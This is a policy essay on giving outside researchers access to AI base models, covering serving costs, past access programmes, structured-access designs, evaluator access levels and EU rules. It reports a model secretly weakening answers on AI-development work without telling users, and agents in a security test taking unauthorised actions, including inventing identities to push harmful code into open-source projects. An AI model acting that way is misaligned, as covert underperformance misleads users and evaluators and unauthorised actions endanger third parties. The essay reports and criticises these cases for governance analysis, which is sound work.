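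Private information raises a similar problem. Someone could give a base model a person's name followed by "home address:" and let it continue. Most of the results might be invented, but the model could have memorised a few real addresses. A filter for personal details would catch many of these addresses. Researchers who study this kind of leak would need an exemption from the filter and rules for handling what they find.

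### Whether "safety" is a cover for competition

Some researchers suspect that companies use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. The dispute over Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, gave them new grounds for suspicion. The model's 319-page system card, which describes its tests and safeguards, revealed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers when it detected work on cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model would not tell users it was doing this. When users made restricted requests about biology and hacking, Anthropic openly redirected them to a weaker model.

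Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic and argued that they would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that it strengthened the argument that companies had used safety hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried.

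Within about a day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguards visible. It did not say it would lift the restrictions themselves.

Howard's objection does not settle Anthropic's motive, because outsiders cannot infer it from the restriction alone. A company that sincerely believes it is more careful than its rivals would want to slow them down while continuing its own research, and so would a company that only wanted to protect its profits. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release, so it had an obvious commercial interest in staying ahead.

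The secrecy is harder to defend on safety grounds. A visible refusal would also have denied help to a dangerous developer, though it would have made the safeguard easier to probe. Hiding the safeguard could mislead honest researchers. For example, an evaluator measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model could do. The 0.03 per cent figure is little reassurance, because the affected requests would be concentrated among people who work on AI.

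OpenAI and Anthropic also both published their pretraining loss for the sake of shared safety standards, although the figures were useful to rivals. This is evidence that competitive concerns do not always stop labs from sharing information, and it fits mixed motives better than simple pretence.

An outsider can learn more about those motives by asking for access that carries little commercial risk. Suppose a hundred known academics asked OpenAI for black-box access to the original GPT-4 base model. Open-weight models have long surpassed the assistant OpenAI built from it, so a rival would gain little by copying the base model, and a criminal could download something better. If OpenAI refused, it could still cite memorised text or the cost of running an old model, but competition and misuse would be weak explanations.

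## Product focus, cost and the record of past access programmes

Besides competition and misuse, OpenAI could cite cost and product focus when refusing a request for GPT-4's base model. Few customers want a base model, and running one takes chips, engineers and support staff that the company could put into products people pay for. OpenAI has offered base models to outsiders before, so there is some record of who wanted them and on what terms.

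### How customers moved to chat

OpenAI's first API for language models, which opened in June 2020, suited base models because a customer sent some text and the model continued it. In March 2023 the company added an interface built around conversations. By July the conversational interface accounted for 97 per cent of API use of GPT models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. In the same announcement, OpenAI set a retirement date for the original GPT-3 base models, partly to make better use of computing capacity, and said it had no plans to release new models publicly through the older interface.

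Base models' share of use must have been below 3 per cent, because the older interface also served models trained to follow instructions. But customers who wanted GPT-4 had to use the chat interface, and price also favoured it. In OpenAI's price lists, the largest GPT-3 base model costs $20 per million tokens, while the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a stronger assistant, costs $1.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how many customers would have chosen a base model as strong and cheap as the assistant.

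OpenAI replaced the retired base models with davinci-002 and babbage-002. It stopped new fine-tuning of both in October 2024, and a year later it listed them among models with "declining usage" that it would shut down. Use of two small models was likely to decline as they aged, regardless of demand for base models in general. But OpenAI's commercial judgement was probably right, because a business that wants a contract summarised has little use for a model that may respond by writing another contract.

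### Why a rarely used model is expensive to run

To write a token, chips have to read the model's weights from memory. One reading can add a token to many texts at once, and engineers call such a group of texts a batch. The cost of each token is roughly:

$$\text{cost per token} = \frac{c}{3600\,b\,v\,u}$$

Here $c$ is the hourly cost of the chips, $b$ the number of texts in the batch, $v$ the tokens written per second for each text, and $u$ the share of time the chips are working.

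Suppose a model occupies eight chips at $3 an hour each and writes 50 tokens a second for each text. With 40 texts in the batch and no idle time, a million tokens cost about $3.30. With one text in the batch, they cost $133. If that one user works for two hours a day and the chips wait for the other 22, the cost is $1,600. (Large batches run somewhat slower, so the real differences are smaller.)

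Requests to a base model can't be processed in the same batch as requests to the assistant made from it, because the two models have different weights. In *Aegaeon*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting waste at Alibaba Cloud, whose model marketplace handles thousands of models. The least popular 94 per cent of 779 models received 1.35 per cent of the requests but held 17.7 per cent of some 30,000 chips. That is about seven chips per model, and about 16 times as many chips per request as the popular models used. *C2CServe* (2026) examined another Alibaba record, covering 89 models over three weeks, and found that 83 per cent of them were active in fewer than a fifth of the hours.

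Engineers have found ways to reduce this waste. Xiang and colleagues' system can switch a chip to another model after any token, even mid-reply. For a group of models with up to 72 billion parameters, it cut the number of chips Alibaba needed from 1,192 to 213. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Ant Group that moves an idle model's weights into a machine's ordinary memory and lends its chips to another model. The system made GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, ready again in about four seconds, while a fresh start took more than four minutes.

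Ant's customers expect quick replies, but a researcher who submits a job overnight can wait four minutes. Research jobs could also use spare time on chips assigned to other models. Shi and colleagues estimate that up to 38 per cent of the time on 1,100 chips serving rarely used models could go to less urgent work, though they call this an idealised upper bound. About 3,000 more chips held models that had received no real requests.

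A frontier company may have far fewer idle chips than Ant. If it has few to spare, research access costs it the sales it gives up. In the example above, a full batch produces 7.2 million tokens an hour. If customers would have paid $10 per million, an hour of research costs the company $72 in lost sales, three times what the chips cost.

Even so, many experiments would be cheap. A test like Yue and colleagues', with 256 attempts at each of 30 problems, takes about 15 million tokens if each attempt uses 2,000. The eight chips could finish it in just over two hours for about $51. If a frontier model cost 20 times as much to run, the test would still cost only about $1,000. Exploratory use wastes more capacity because the chips sit idle while someone reads four continuations and picks one. Researchers also tend to want access at the same time, before conference deadlines. A company can queue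 batch jobs, which is much cheaper than keeping spare chips for the rush.

Staff may cost more than chips. Eight chips at $3 an hour each cost about $210,000 for a whole year, which may well be less than a frontier company spends on one engineer. Staff have to keep an old model working as the software around it changes, check applicants and answer their questions, and none of this work shrinks when the model is idle.

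### Claude Opus 3 after retirement

Anthropic gives similar reasons for retiring its assistants. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. Anthropic also accepts that retiring models restricts research, since there is still much to learn by comparing past models with newer ones.

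Readers of the LessWrong post *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* doubted the point about cost. One asked how it fit with OpenAI having around 100 models in its API. Another expected that running a model once a month would take negligible compute, unless its software was hard to set up.

A formula from Xiang and colleagues helps to sort this out. If $M$ models each receive $\lambda$ requests a second at random times, and each request takes $T$ seconds, the expected number of models in use at any moment is:

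$$E[m] = M\left(1 - e^{-\lambda T}\right)$$

At Alibaba, a typical model got a request every 27 seconds and took about 17 seconds to answer it, so 47 of every 100 such models would be busy at once. If each model got one request an hour, about 0.5 of every 100 would be busy at once on average. The need for chips grows in proportion to the number of models, as Anthropic says, but it grows very slowly for rarely used models whose chips can be freed between requests. Anthropic's argument is stronger for engineers' time.

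Anthropic has since made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to all paying users of its chat service, and to others through the API on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to grant those requests "liberally". It chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers find the model unusually compelling, and it did not commit to doing the same for later models.

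A base model would probably attract less use than Opus 3, which is an assistant and has paying customers among its admirers. But the exception made for Opus 3 shows that Anthropic can keep an old model running when it thinks the reasons are good enough.

Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise does not clearly cover a base model that customers never used. Extending it to base models would cost little, since a model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Without the base model's weights, nobody could later compare Opus 3 with the model it came from.

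### The withdrawal of Codex

OpenAI started its best-documented research programme as an apology. Since 2021 the company had offered Codex, a family of models trained on code, as a free trial with tight usage limits. According to janus's *impressions from base gpt 4*, one of these models, code-davinci-002, was the base model for GPT-3.5.

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end its Codex service on 23 March. OpenAI wrote in its notice, which a user copied into the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, that newer GPT-3.5 models had made Codex unnecessary for coding. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, counted 96 computer-science papers with Codex in their abstracts and thought that this was an undercount. They pointed out that repeating the experiments on GPT-3.5 would not be enough, because if the results differed,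 nobody could tell whether the paper was wrong or the new model behaved differently.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to keep Codex running for researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quotes him as writing, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model." A spokesperson, Logan Kilpatrick, defended the original decision on the grounds that Codex had always been a limited free trial. Because Codex earned nothing, OpenAI could not have learned from its sales figures how many researchers depended on it.

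Kapoor and Narayanan were not satisfied with OpenAI's terms for researcher access. Researchers had to fill in a form, and OpenAI did not explain who counted as a researcher, how long a decision would take or how many people it would accept. Access would last only "for a limited period of time". These terms would make it hard for a doctoral student to plan a two-year project.

OpenAI did support the model for a while. On 2 June 2023 its staff dealt with a 15-minute fault, according to OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023). Its retirement schedule gives a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024, so researchers seem to have gained a little over nine months of access. OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, though "preview" models may get as little as two weeks.

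Many who protested probably wanted Codex for writing code, which assistants now do better. Others wanted a base model. In *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, one person offered to relay requests to code-davinci-002 for AI safety researchers and creative writers. The post recommended loom, a program that arranges alternative continuations in a tree so the user can choose which to extend.

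The post describes davinci-002 as already public, so the post appeared after OpenAI announced its own arrangement for researchers. Some people apparently found a private go-between easier than the official form, or expected OpenAI to turn them down. This was also bad for OpenAI, because a go-between makes it harder to know who is using the model.

### Who could use GPT-4's base model

Accounts of access to GPT-4's base model conflict. The user who started the 2023 LessWrong thread wrote that OpenAI gave access "very selectively". In mid-2026, a commenter on *Model access for third parties* recalled that OpenAI had given access liberally. The commenter said outsiders could have got it by sending a message on Slack, but most didn't care because the post-trained model was so much more useful. A second commenter had the same understanding.

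Neither account is strong evidence. The 2023 user wrote at the time but was asking others for their impressions, and seems to have known about the selection only as an outsider. The 2026 commenter relied on memory, and the second commenter may have heard the same stories.

The mention of Slack suggests how both could be right. People can usually send a company's staff a Slack message only if they already share a channel with them. Access may have been easy for researchers with friends at OpenAI and almost unknown to everyone else. In that case, the people who "didn't care" were mostly members of one small circle, and their lack of interest is weak evidence of how linguists or social scientists who never heard of the offer would have responded. This seems the most likely explanation, but only OpenAI has the numbers to check it.

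Researchers could also apply formally to OpenAI for access. A user of OpenAI's forum reported in *Researcher Access Grant* that the application form offered "GPT-4 Base Access" alongside ordinary access and fine-tuning. The user showed no interest in it, complained that GPT-4 was outdated, and asked about credits for the newer and cheaper GPT-4o mini. Because the post mentions GPT-4o mini, it dates from mid-2024 or later, when GPT-4 was more than a year old. The option shows that OpenAI was willing to consider requests for base access, but not how many it granted.

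OpenAI's published terms for its researcher programme no longer mention base models. The company offers up to $1,000 in credits for its publicly available models, reviews applications every three months and gives researchers a year to use the credits. OpenAI once charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-4's output. At that price, $1,000 would buy about 17 million tokens, barely enough for one test like Yue and colleagues'. The programme's suggested topics include how models work mechanistically and what outsiders can infer about their training. Both are difficult to study through a finished product.

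Other informal routes may have closed. A commenter on the 2026 post said that non-public models had become harder for outsiders to get and might now require government approval to access.

Evaluators do not always disclose what access they have, which makes the record harder to assess. One participant in the same discussion thought this could be reasonable, because other organisations might start pestering the company for equal treatment. Another replied that a company can ignore such requests with almost no effort. That seems right, but a company that considers each request seriously will spend more staff time as requests increase. If it expects this, it has a reason not to disclose the exceptions it makes.

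### Low value or poor terms

The 2026 commenter's explanation for the lack of interest is plausible for people who wanted a tool, since GPT-4's assistant version was better than the base model at nearly everything they might want done. Another commenter on *Model access for third parties* distinguished between using AI to speed up work and studying AI itself. People who study a model may need a version that nobody would choose as a tool, so demand from people who want a tool is a poor guide to that version's value for research.

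The terms also discouraged the people who were interested. Because janus was still waiting for permission to publish output, the notes have the word "redacted" in place of an impressive passage. A researcher who cannot show the evidence will struggle to publish a paper. Without a promised end date, researchers also risk losing access to the model halfway through a project.

Interest in base models has probably grown since 2023, as the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds abilities and the experiments on injected thoughts both came later. Researchers also use base models when the terms are good. Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of open-weight models, which they could do without needing permission or risking a shutdown.

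The best evidence that outside access has low value is that early access to GPT-4's base model produced little more than informal notes. If outsiders really could get access just by asking, one might have expected more. Publishing restrictions may explain part of this, and so may the small number of people who knew about the offer. The record is still a reason to start with researchers who have a specific experiment in mind, since access motivated by general curiosity produced little.

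Low demand also makes a programme cheaper. Each token costs more when few people use a model, but the total bill stays small if the company runs the model only when jobs are waiting. A company can reasonably say that base models are a bad product, but it is harder to argue that a few dozen researchers would seriously burden a business with millions of customers, unless staff time costs much more than the computing.

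Companies may have other reasons that they are less likely to mention. *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* suggests that they fear headlines about researchers getting a model to do frightening things. A base model's output could easily lead to such headlines. GPT-4's base model sometimes produced warnings that janus was playing with "cursed technology". A text predictor can write horror stories as easily as recipes, but such warnings would still look alarming in a newspaper.

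The same post repeats a suggestion that companies withhold access to get safety researchers to work for them. If outsiders could study the best models from a university, fewer would need to join the company. The post's writer doubted that this motive was real or important, and OpenAI's apparent willingness to give independent researchers GPT-4's base model supports that doubt. Even if withholding access benefits employers, it may not benefit their own safety staff. One commenter on the 2026 post argued that safety researchers at any AI company should expect another company to be in the lead when their work matters most, and would then need outside access themselves.

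## Structured access for vetted researchers

A company can give outside researchers access to a base model without publishing the weights. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, who studies AI governance, defined structured access as constructing "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user" by technical and often bureaucratic means. The controls should stop users from causing harm with the system, intentionally or not, and from altering or copying it to escape the controls. Bucknall and Trager, who quote the definition, add that researchers should get the minimum access their work requires.

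Refusal training gives a company some control over how people use an assistant. Users can easily get around a base model's refusals, so the company has to rely on the interface, the contract and its choice of researchers. The minimum-access rule helps, because many base-model projects, such as studies of calibration, need little more than log-probabilities.

### Five designs

| Design | What the researcher sends | What the researcher receives | Main risk it reduces | Research it rules out |
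|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Prompts, and sometimes training data | Text, log-probabilities, sometimes a fine-tuned model to query | Theft of the weights | Most work on internals |
| Remote computation | Code for the company to run | The results of the code | Theft of the weights during work on internals | Open-ended exploration of internals |
| Secure enclave (protected hardware that hides data even from the machine's owner) | Encrypted tests | Scores, with proof of which program ran | Either side learning the other's secrets | Very large computations, and work the company needs to watch |
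| On-site work | Their own code, run in the company's building | A broad view of the model, but only checked notes to take home | Copying and stolen accounts | Long projects, and work by people who cannot travel |
| Temporary employee-level access | Anything a member of staff could send | Much of what staff can see | Misuse by strangers | Work by anyone the company would not take on |

Bucknall and Trager recommend a research interface that would show logits, let researchers choose the sampling method, allow fine-tuning and keep old versions available after new releases. The company would also disclose a model's size and some information about its training, and offer "model families", groups of models that differ in one respect, such as size or amount of fine-tuning. A family that varied the amount of fine-tuning would naturally include a base model, which has none. But a company could also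 satisfy the recommendation with three sizes of the same assistant, so researchers who need the base model should request it explicitly.

In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) examined six developers and found that researchers often had no access to base models. They also warn that a company might put a slightly different model behind its research interface than the one it sells. Researchers can check an assistant for this by sending the same prompts to both interfaces, but this doesn't work for a private base model because nobody outside the company has another copy. The company could publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the weights, as soon as training ends, but researchers would still need evidence that the server was running those weights.

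Remote computation extends structured access to a model's internals. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a version in which the researcher writes and debugs code on a mock model with mock data. The company then runs the code on the real model, and the researcher downloads the results. Researchers could use this method to test whether an assistant's refusal pattern carries over to its base model. The code would record the assistant's activations on harmful and harmless requests, subtract one average from the other, add the difference to the base model's activations and count the refusals. The company would have to share only the refusal rates.

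The company would have to inspect the code, since a program could return the weights as its "results". It could also limit the size of the results. In a model with a width of 8,192 and two bytes per number, one activation pattern takes up about 16 kilobytes, so a 10-megabyte limit would allow about 600 of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, returning the model's final matrix would take more than 160 results of that size, and returning the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take 200,000.

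Interpretability researchers disagree about how far this approach can go. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought researchers could map where a computation happens without seeing the numbers. Another replied that such a map would still reveal much of the architecture, including the number and size of the model's parts. Remote computation also suits planned experiments better than exploration, in which a researcher sees something odd in the raw activations and decides where to look next.

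In a secure enclave, the company loads the weights, an evaluator loads the test questions, and neither can read what the other supplied. This is useful when a test would lose its value if the developer trained on it. The hardware could also prove that the program used the base model whose hash the company published. Charnock and colleagues point out that current enclaves need all parties to be online at once, and that such privacy-preserving tools still need to become more efficient on large computations.

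Enclaves also conflict with monitoring, because a company that cannot see the prompts cannot notice someone asking a base model for help making a weapon. They are therefore poorly suited to free sampling from a model that rarely refuses, and better suited to fixed tests that return only scores.

On-site work gives the company close control over what leaves the building. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including personnel screening, escorts and rooms for reading documents. These precautions take staff time, and a second team that wants to repeat the work also has to travel to the site.

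Ryan Greenblatt's access to Anthropic's models in 2024 relied mainly on trust and a contract. Greenblatt became a contractor to study whether a model would scheme against its training, and later published the project. The contract barred Greenblatt from disclosing non-public information from the work without Anthropic's written permission. Greenblatt asked for as little pay as possible and received no shares.

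This arrangement gives a researcher the most freedom, but a company could hardly extend it to a hundred people. It also creates a conflict of interest, because anyone who hopes for a second contract has a reason to soften their criticism of the company. Greenblatt thinks the conflict is much smaller when the researcher has no shares in the company and no permanent job there. That seems right, but researchers who depend on a company for access have some of the same incentive under any arrangement.

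A research interface with log-probabilities would be enough for most of the base-model projects that researchers have proposed, and remote computation would cover many of the rest. Companies would need the other three designs only for unusual cases.

### Access levels for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level combines permission to use the model, information about it, and time to do the work.

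| Level | Use of the model | Information from the company | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample text from checkpoints and helpful-only versions, read the model's reasoning, switch filters off | Hidden instructions, topics left out of the training data, how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also fine-tune, read log-probabilities and control sampling | Also details of the company's own tests and of its settings in use | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
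| 3 | Also inspect all activations and gradients, and set the training objective | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the results |

They think companies could offer level 2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is less time than even level 1 requires.

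This scheme also has no separate entry for base models, which would count only as checkpoints. The levels mainly measure how deeply an outsider can examine a model, but a base-model researcher may need only shallow access to a version that evaluators rarely request. A company could even reach level 3 while offering only post-training checkpoints. The scheme would be more useful to basic researchers if companies stated which checkpoints they offered at each level.

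The two groups also need different amounts of time. Evaluators usually work towards a release date, and Charnock and colleagues note that deeper access, such as to log-probabilities, can partly make up for a short deadline. Researchers studying an older base model have no release date to meet, so they can wait for spare computing capacity, but they may need the same checkpoint to stay available for a year or more.

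### One project from application to publication

Suppose two linguists want to test whether a base model refuses more often when it writes as a librarian than as a henchman. They have 100 harmful requests from a public test set and 20 character labels, which combine to make 2,000 prompts. They want to run these in plain text, first on the checkpoint the company used to start post-training and then on the assistant made from it.

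In their application, the linguists name their university and funders, describe the experiment and attach the prompts. The programme confirms their identities with the university and gives each a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to get in.

The detailed plan also protects the linguists, whose 2,000 requests for help with crimes would look like an attack without a plan on file. Harrington and Vermeulen relay a proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that researchers register their plans in advance, so that staff can check flagged activity against those plans.

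The linguists can do much of the work without generating any text. They choose a set of refusal openings, none of which is the beginning of another, and add up their probabilities:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid x) = \sum_k P(r_k \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $r_k$ is one of the openings. If the model gives "I cannot" a probability of 20 per cent, "I'm sorry" 9 per cent and "I won't" 6 per cent, the refusal rate is 35 per cent. Charnock and colleagues class log-probabilities as deeper access than sampled text, but they are safer here because the linguists receive numbers and the model never writes an answer to a harmful request.

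This method misses refusals that nobody thought to list, such as "I don't understand the question". The linguists therefore also sample 25 continuations of each prompt and stop each one after 40 tokens, which is usually long enough to show whether the model is refusing but too short for detailed instructions. This produces 50,000 continuations, or 2 million tokens, from each model. A cap of 10 million generated tokens would leave room for a trial run and a repeat, but would be far too low for anyone trying to copy the model. The project would also need an exemption from the company's filters.

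Logging is harder to settle. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic's outside evaluators use an API that keeps none of their data. This stops the company from studying the evaluators' tests, but it leaves no record if someone misuses a model. For a base model, the company could keep encrypted logs that a separate security team could open only after an automatic alarm. It could tell the researchers whenever that happened and delete the logs a few months after the project ended.

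Before the linguists publish, reviewers check the paper for dangerous instructions, personal details and any trade secrets listed in the contract. They are not allowed to object to a finding because it embarrasses the company. Reviewers should be able to clear a table of refusal rates quickly, but they would need to look more closely at a paper that quoted long continuations.

The accounts expire after six months, but the company keeps the checkpoint available for two years so a journal's referee can ask for another test or a different team can repeat the work. Charnock and colleagues say that temporary accounts that close automatically are already common in other industries.

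Suppose an alarm suspends the linguists' accounts in the fourth month. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that companies give reasons for such decisions, have independent reviewers hear appeals, offer researchers a fast track and guarantee a response time. A base-model programme should also add the lost weeks to the end of the project, since a false alarm could otherwise use up much of the researchers' remaining time.

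### Who should choose the researchers

At present the companies usually decide which researchers get access. They know their models best, and they would take much of the blame if a researcher did harm. But they can turn down a project because it might embarrass them, and Harrington and Vermeulen found that the companies' selection processes were often opaque and possibly understaffed. They cite Longpre and colleagues, who found that applicants had a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped them get access. That fits stories of people getting access to GPT-4's base model through a Slack message.

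Companies could make access decisions more predictable while keeping control of them. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, propose that companies commit in advance to rules for granting and revoking each kind of access for each group of users. Their example is OpenAI's safety framework at the time, which mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but had no criteria for who counted as trusted. Published criteria would let a rejected applicant show that a company had broken its own rules, though the company would still write those rules.

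Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research could weigh the costs and benefits of each project. They also consider a separate organisation to mediate between developers and researchers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want an independent body to decide how tightly to control each AI system. They argue that developers can act quickly but nobody verifies their decisions, and that regulators have authority but are slow and set coarse limits.

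Toh and Jain sort systems into three tiers by capability, autonomy, area of use, and purpose and safety record. Each system goes in the highest tier that any of these indicates. A frontier base model has little autonomy, but its capability alone would put it in the top tier, which is open only to vetted organisations and requires identity checks and full logs. An independent researcher such as janus, who belongs to no such organisation, might therefore get no access.

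A public body could also host the models. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane proposed this for the National AI Research Resource, a planned US programme to give academics computing power and data. Under the proposal, researchers could spend their public computing budgets on models hosted by the programme or by companies. Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would have to apply for those with a high potential for misuse. Anderljung and colleagues expected companies to be the hardest to persuade, and suggested starting with models made by academics.

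An independent panel has its own bias toward refusal, because its members could face severe criticism if they approved someone who caused a disaster, but few people would blame them for a discovery that never happened. They might be even more cautious than the company, and they cannot grant access that the company refuses to supply.

A sensible compromise would let the company set the security requirements, the number of places and the total computing budget, while a panel would choose the projects. The company could veto a project only on security grounds, with written reasons. These limits would make it harder for the company to exclude a critic by claiming a general preference for other research topics.

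Whoever decides on access should publish the number of applications, refusals, alarms and confirmed cases of misuse. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, found little empirical evidence about the risks and benefits of different kinds of access. They also warned that if today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not, too much caution now could waste the best period for safety research. A small programme would produce some of the missing evidence at limited risk.

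### What European rules require

European rules come closest to giving outsiders a claim to access. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models that could cause serious harm across the EU. Companies that sign it promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after a model goes on sale. The evaluators should get the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented with regard to the systemic risk".

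The code is voluntary. Companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show this in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The people who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations for the most advanced models, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

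The code does not clearly entitle anyone to a base model. Its example of the version with the fewest mitigations is a helpful-only model, "if it exists", so a company that has one can offer it. If the company doesn't, an evaluator could argue that the base model qualifies because it has had no refusal training. The company could reply that a text predictor does not "correspond" to the assistant it sells, or that an assistant with its filters off is the closest available match.

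The rules on testing before release give evaluators a better argument. Under the European Commission's code, tests should match likely attackers' ability to draw out a model's capabilities. If an attacker could steal the base weights and fine-tune them, an adequate test might require an evaluator to fine-tune them too. The code also mentions access to activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate". But the argument covers only tests for serious risks, and the company and its evaluators would have to agree that the base model was necessary.

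Basic research has a weaker claim because the promised access exists to help companies monitor risk. The code names four risks that companies must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The linguists with the librarian and the henchman might say that their work bears on loss of control, but someone measuring how well a base model imitates diaries could hardly say the same. The code lists supporting scientific study with academics as one way to monitor a model, but only as an example.

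The code also leaves much of the choice of evaluators to the companies. They publish the criteria evaluators must meet, which can be stricter for access to versions with few safeguards than for the ordinary product. To test a model before release, outside evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, suitable security and an agreement to protect confidential information. If a company searches early and finds nobody qualified, it can go ahead without an outside test, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

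The EU gives researchers a stronger legal position when they study very large online platforms. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator vets the researchers and can require a platform to give them data for research on systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen report that AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics used the article to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. Article 40 is much less helpful for getting access to a base model, because it covers a platform's data and a private base model may never have been part of a platform.

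A law could apply the same procedure to base models. Its supporters could argue that basic research finds risks nobody has yet listed, and that companies should not choose who studies them. But a company would have to supply chips for as long as researchers used its model, whereas a platform can give them a copy of existing data. A base model can also produce new dangerous material on request. And the law would have to specify which checkpoint companies must provide, or a company could comply by offering an early one of little scientific value.

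Affiliation rules could shut out some of the people who have studied base models most closely. The Digital Services Act requires vetted researchers to belong to a research organisation, such as a university. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that this kind of definition may exclude groups that combine research with advocacy. A law for base models could let independent researchers qualify through a sponsor that takes responsibility for their security.

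### Publication and safe harbours

Access is of limited use to science if the company can suppress the results. Under the Commission's code, a company may not delay or block an evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless it has an exceptional reason, such as a material increase in serious risk. It also may not train its models on the evaluator's tests without permission.

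The code also contains a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people for research done within agreed limits. Companies may not retaliate by legal or technical means, which should rule out lawsuits and closed accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's published procedure for reporting weaknesses.

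These terms favour the researcher far more than Greenblatt's contract did, since evaluators can eventually publish without the company's approval. A base-model programme could adopt them almost unchanged. An independent judge needs to decide when the exception for serious risk applies, because a company could otherwise delay an unflattering paper by calling it dangerous.

Bucknall and Trager would give sensitive information about a model's training only to the most trusted researchers, and accept that this might limit what those researchers can publish. The company and the researchers should therefore agree before the project starts on exactly which facts are secret. The linguists, for example, would have to name the stages of training between their two models but would not need the recipe for any stage.

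American researchers who test products without permission also worry about laws against hacking and against bypassing copyright protection. Harrington and Vermeulen explain that a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, *Van Buren v. United States*, narrowed the main hacking law. Under the ruling, a person who is allowed to use a database does not break that law just by using it for an improper purpose. It remains unclear how such laws apply to someone who gets a model to produce forbidden content.

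Written permission makes a vetted researcher much less vulnerable to hacking laws. Losing access is the more realistic threat, so the contract should protect the researcher's access as well as protecting them from legal action. It could bar the company from ending a project early for anything in the approved plan, even if the results are unwelcome. The programme could also publish a list of approved projects at the start, so that unreported findings would be easier to notice.

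### Restrictions and a paused programme in 2026

In 2026, access to some of the most capable models came to depend on the user's country. In September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that only selected US organisations could use Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it controlled access because of the model's sensitive abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and that it was working to admit more users. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as the generally available Claude Fable 5.1, but lets vetted users do work that Fable blocks.

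Anthropic already had a system for vetting organisations and giving them looser restrictions on the same underlying model. It could reuse much of that system to vet base-model researchers, but it would still have to provide and monitor a separate model.

The previous model, Mythos 5, had also gone only to selected US organisations after a US government review, but the UK's AI Security Institute was allowed to test it. Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and Ticong notes that the reason for the different treatment is unclear. The refusal does not necessarily breach the EU code, which requires an adequate number of evaluators but does not name any.

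The institute's tests had already shown one danger of outside evaluations. The institute gave AI agents internet access and switched off the companies' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of which involved Mythos 5. One agent invented identities to try to get harmful code accepted into real open-source software. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

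Anthropic said that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. The pause was reasonable because agents in those tests could reach real systems, and vetting researchers is not enough when the model itself can act. But the incident gives a company little reason to stop a researcher from reading a base model's log-probabilities, because the researcher's program has no tools or internet connection and only returns numbers.

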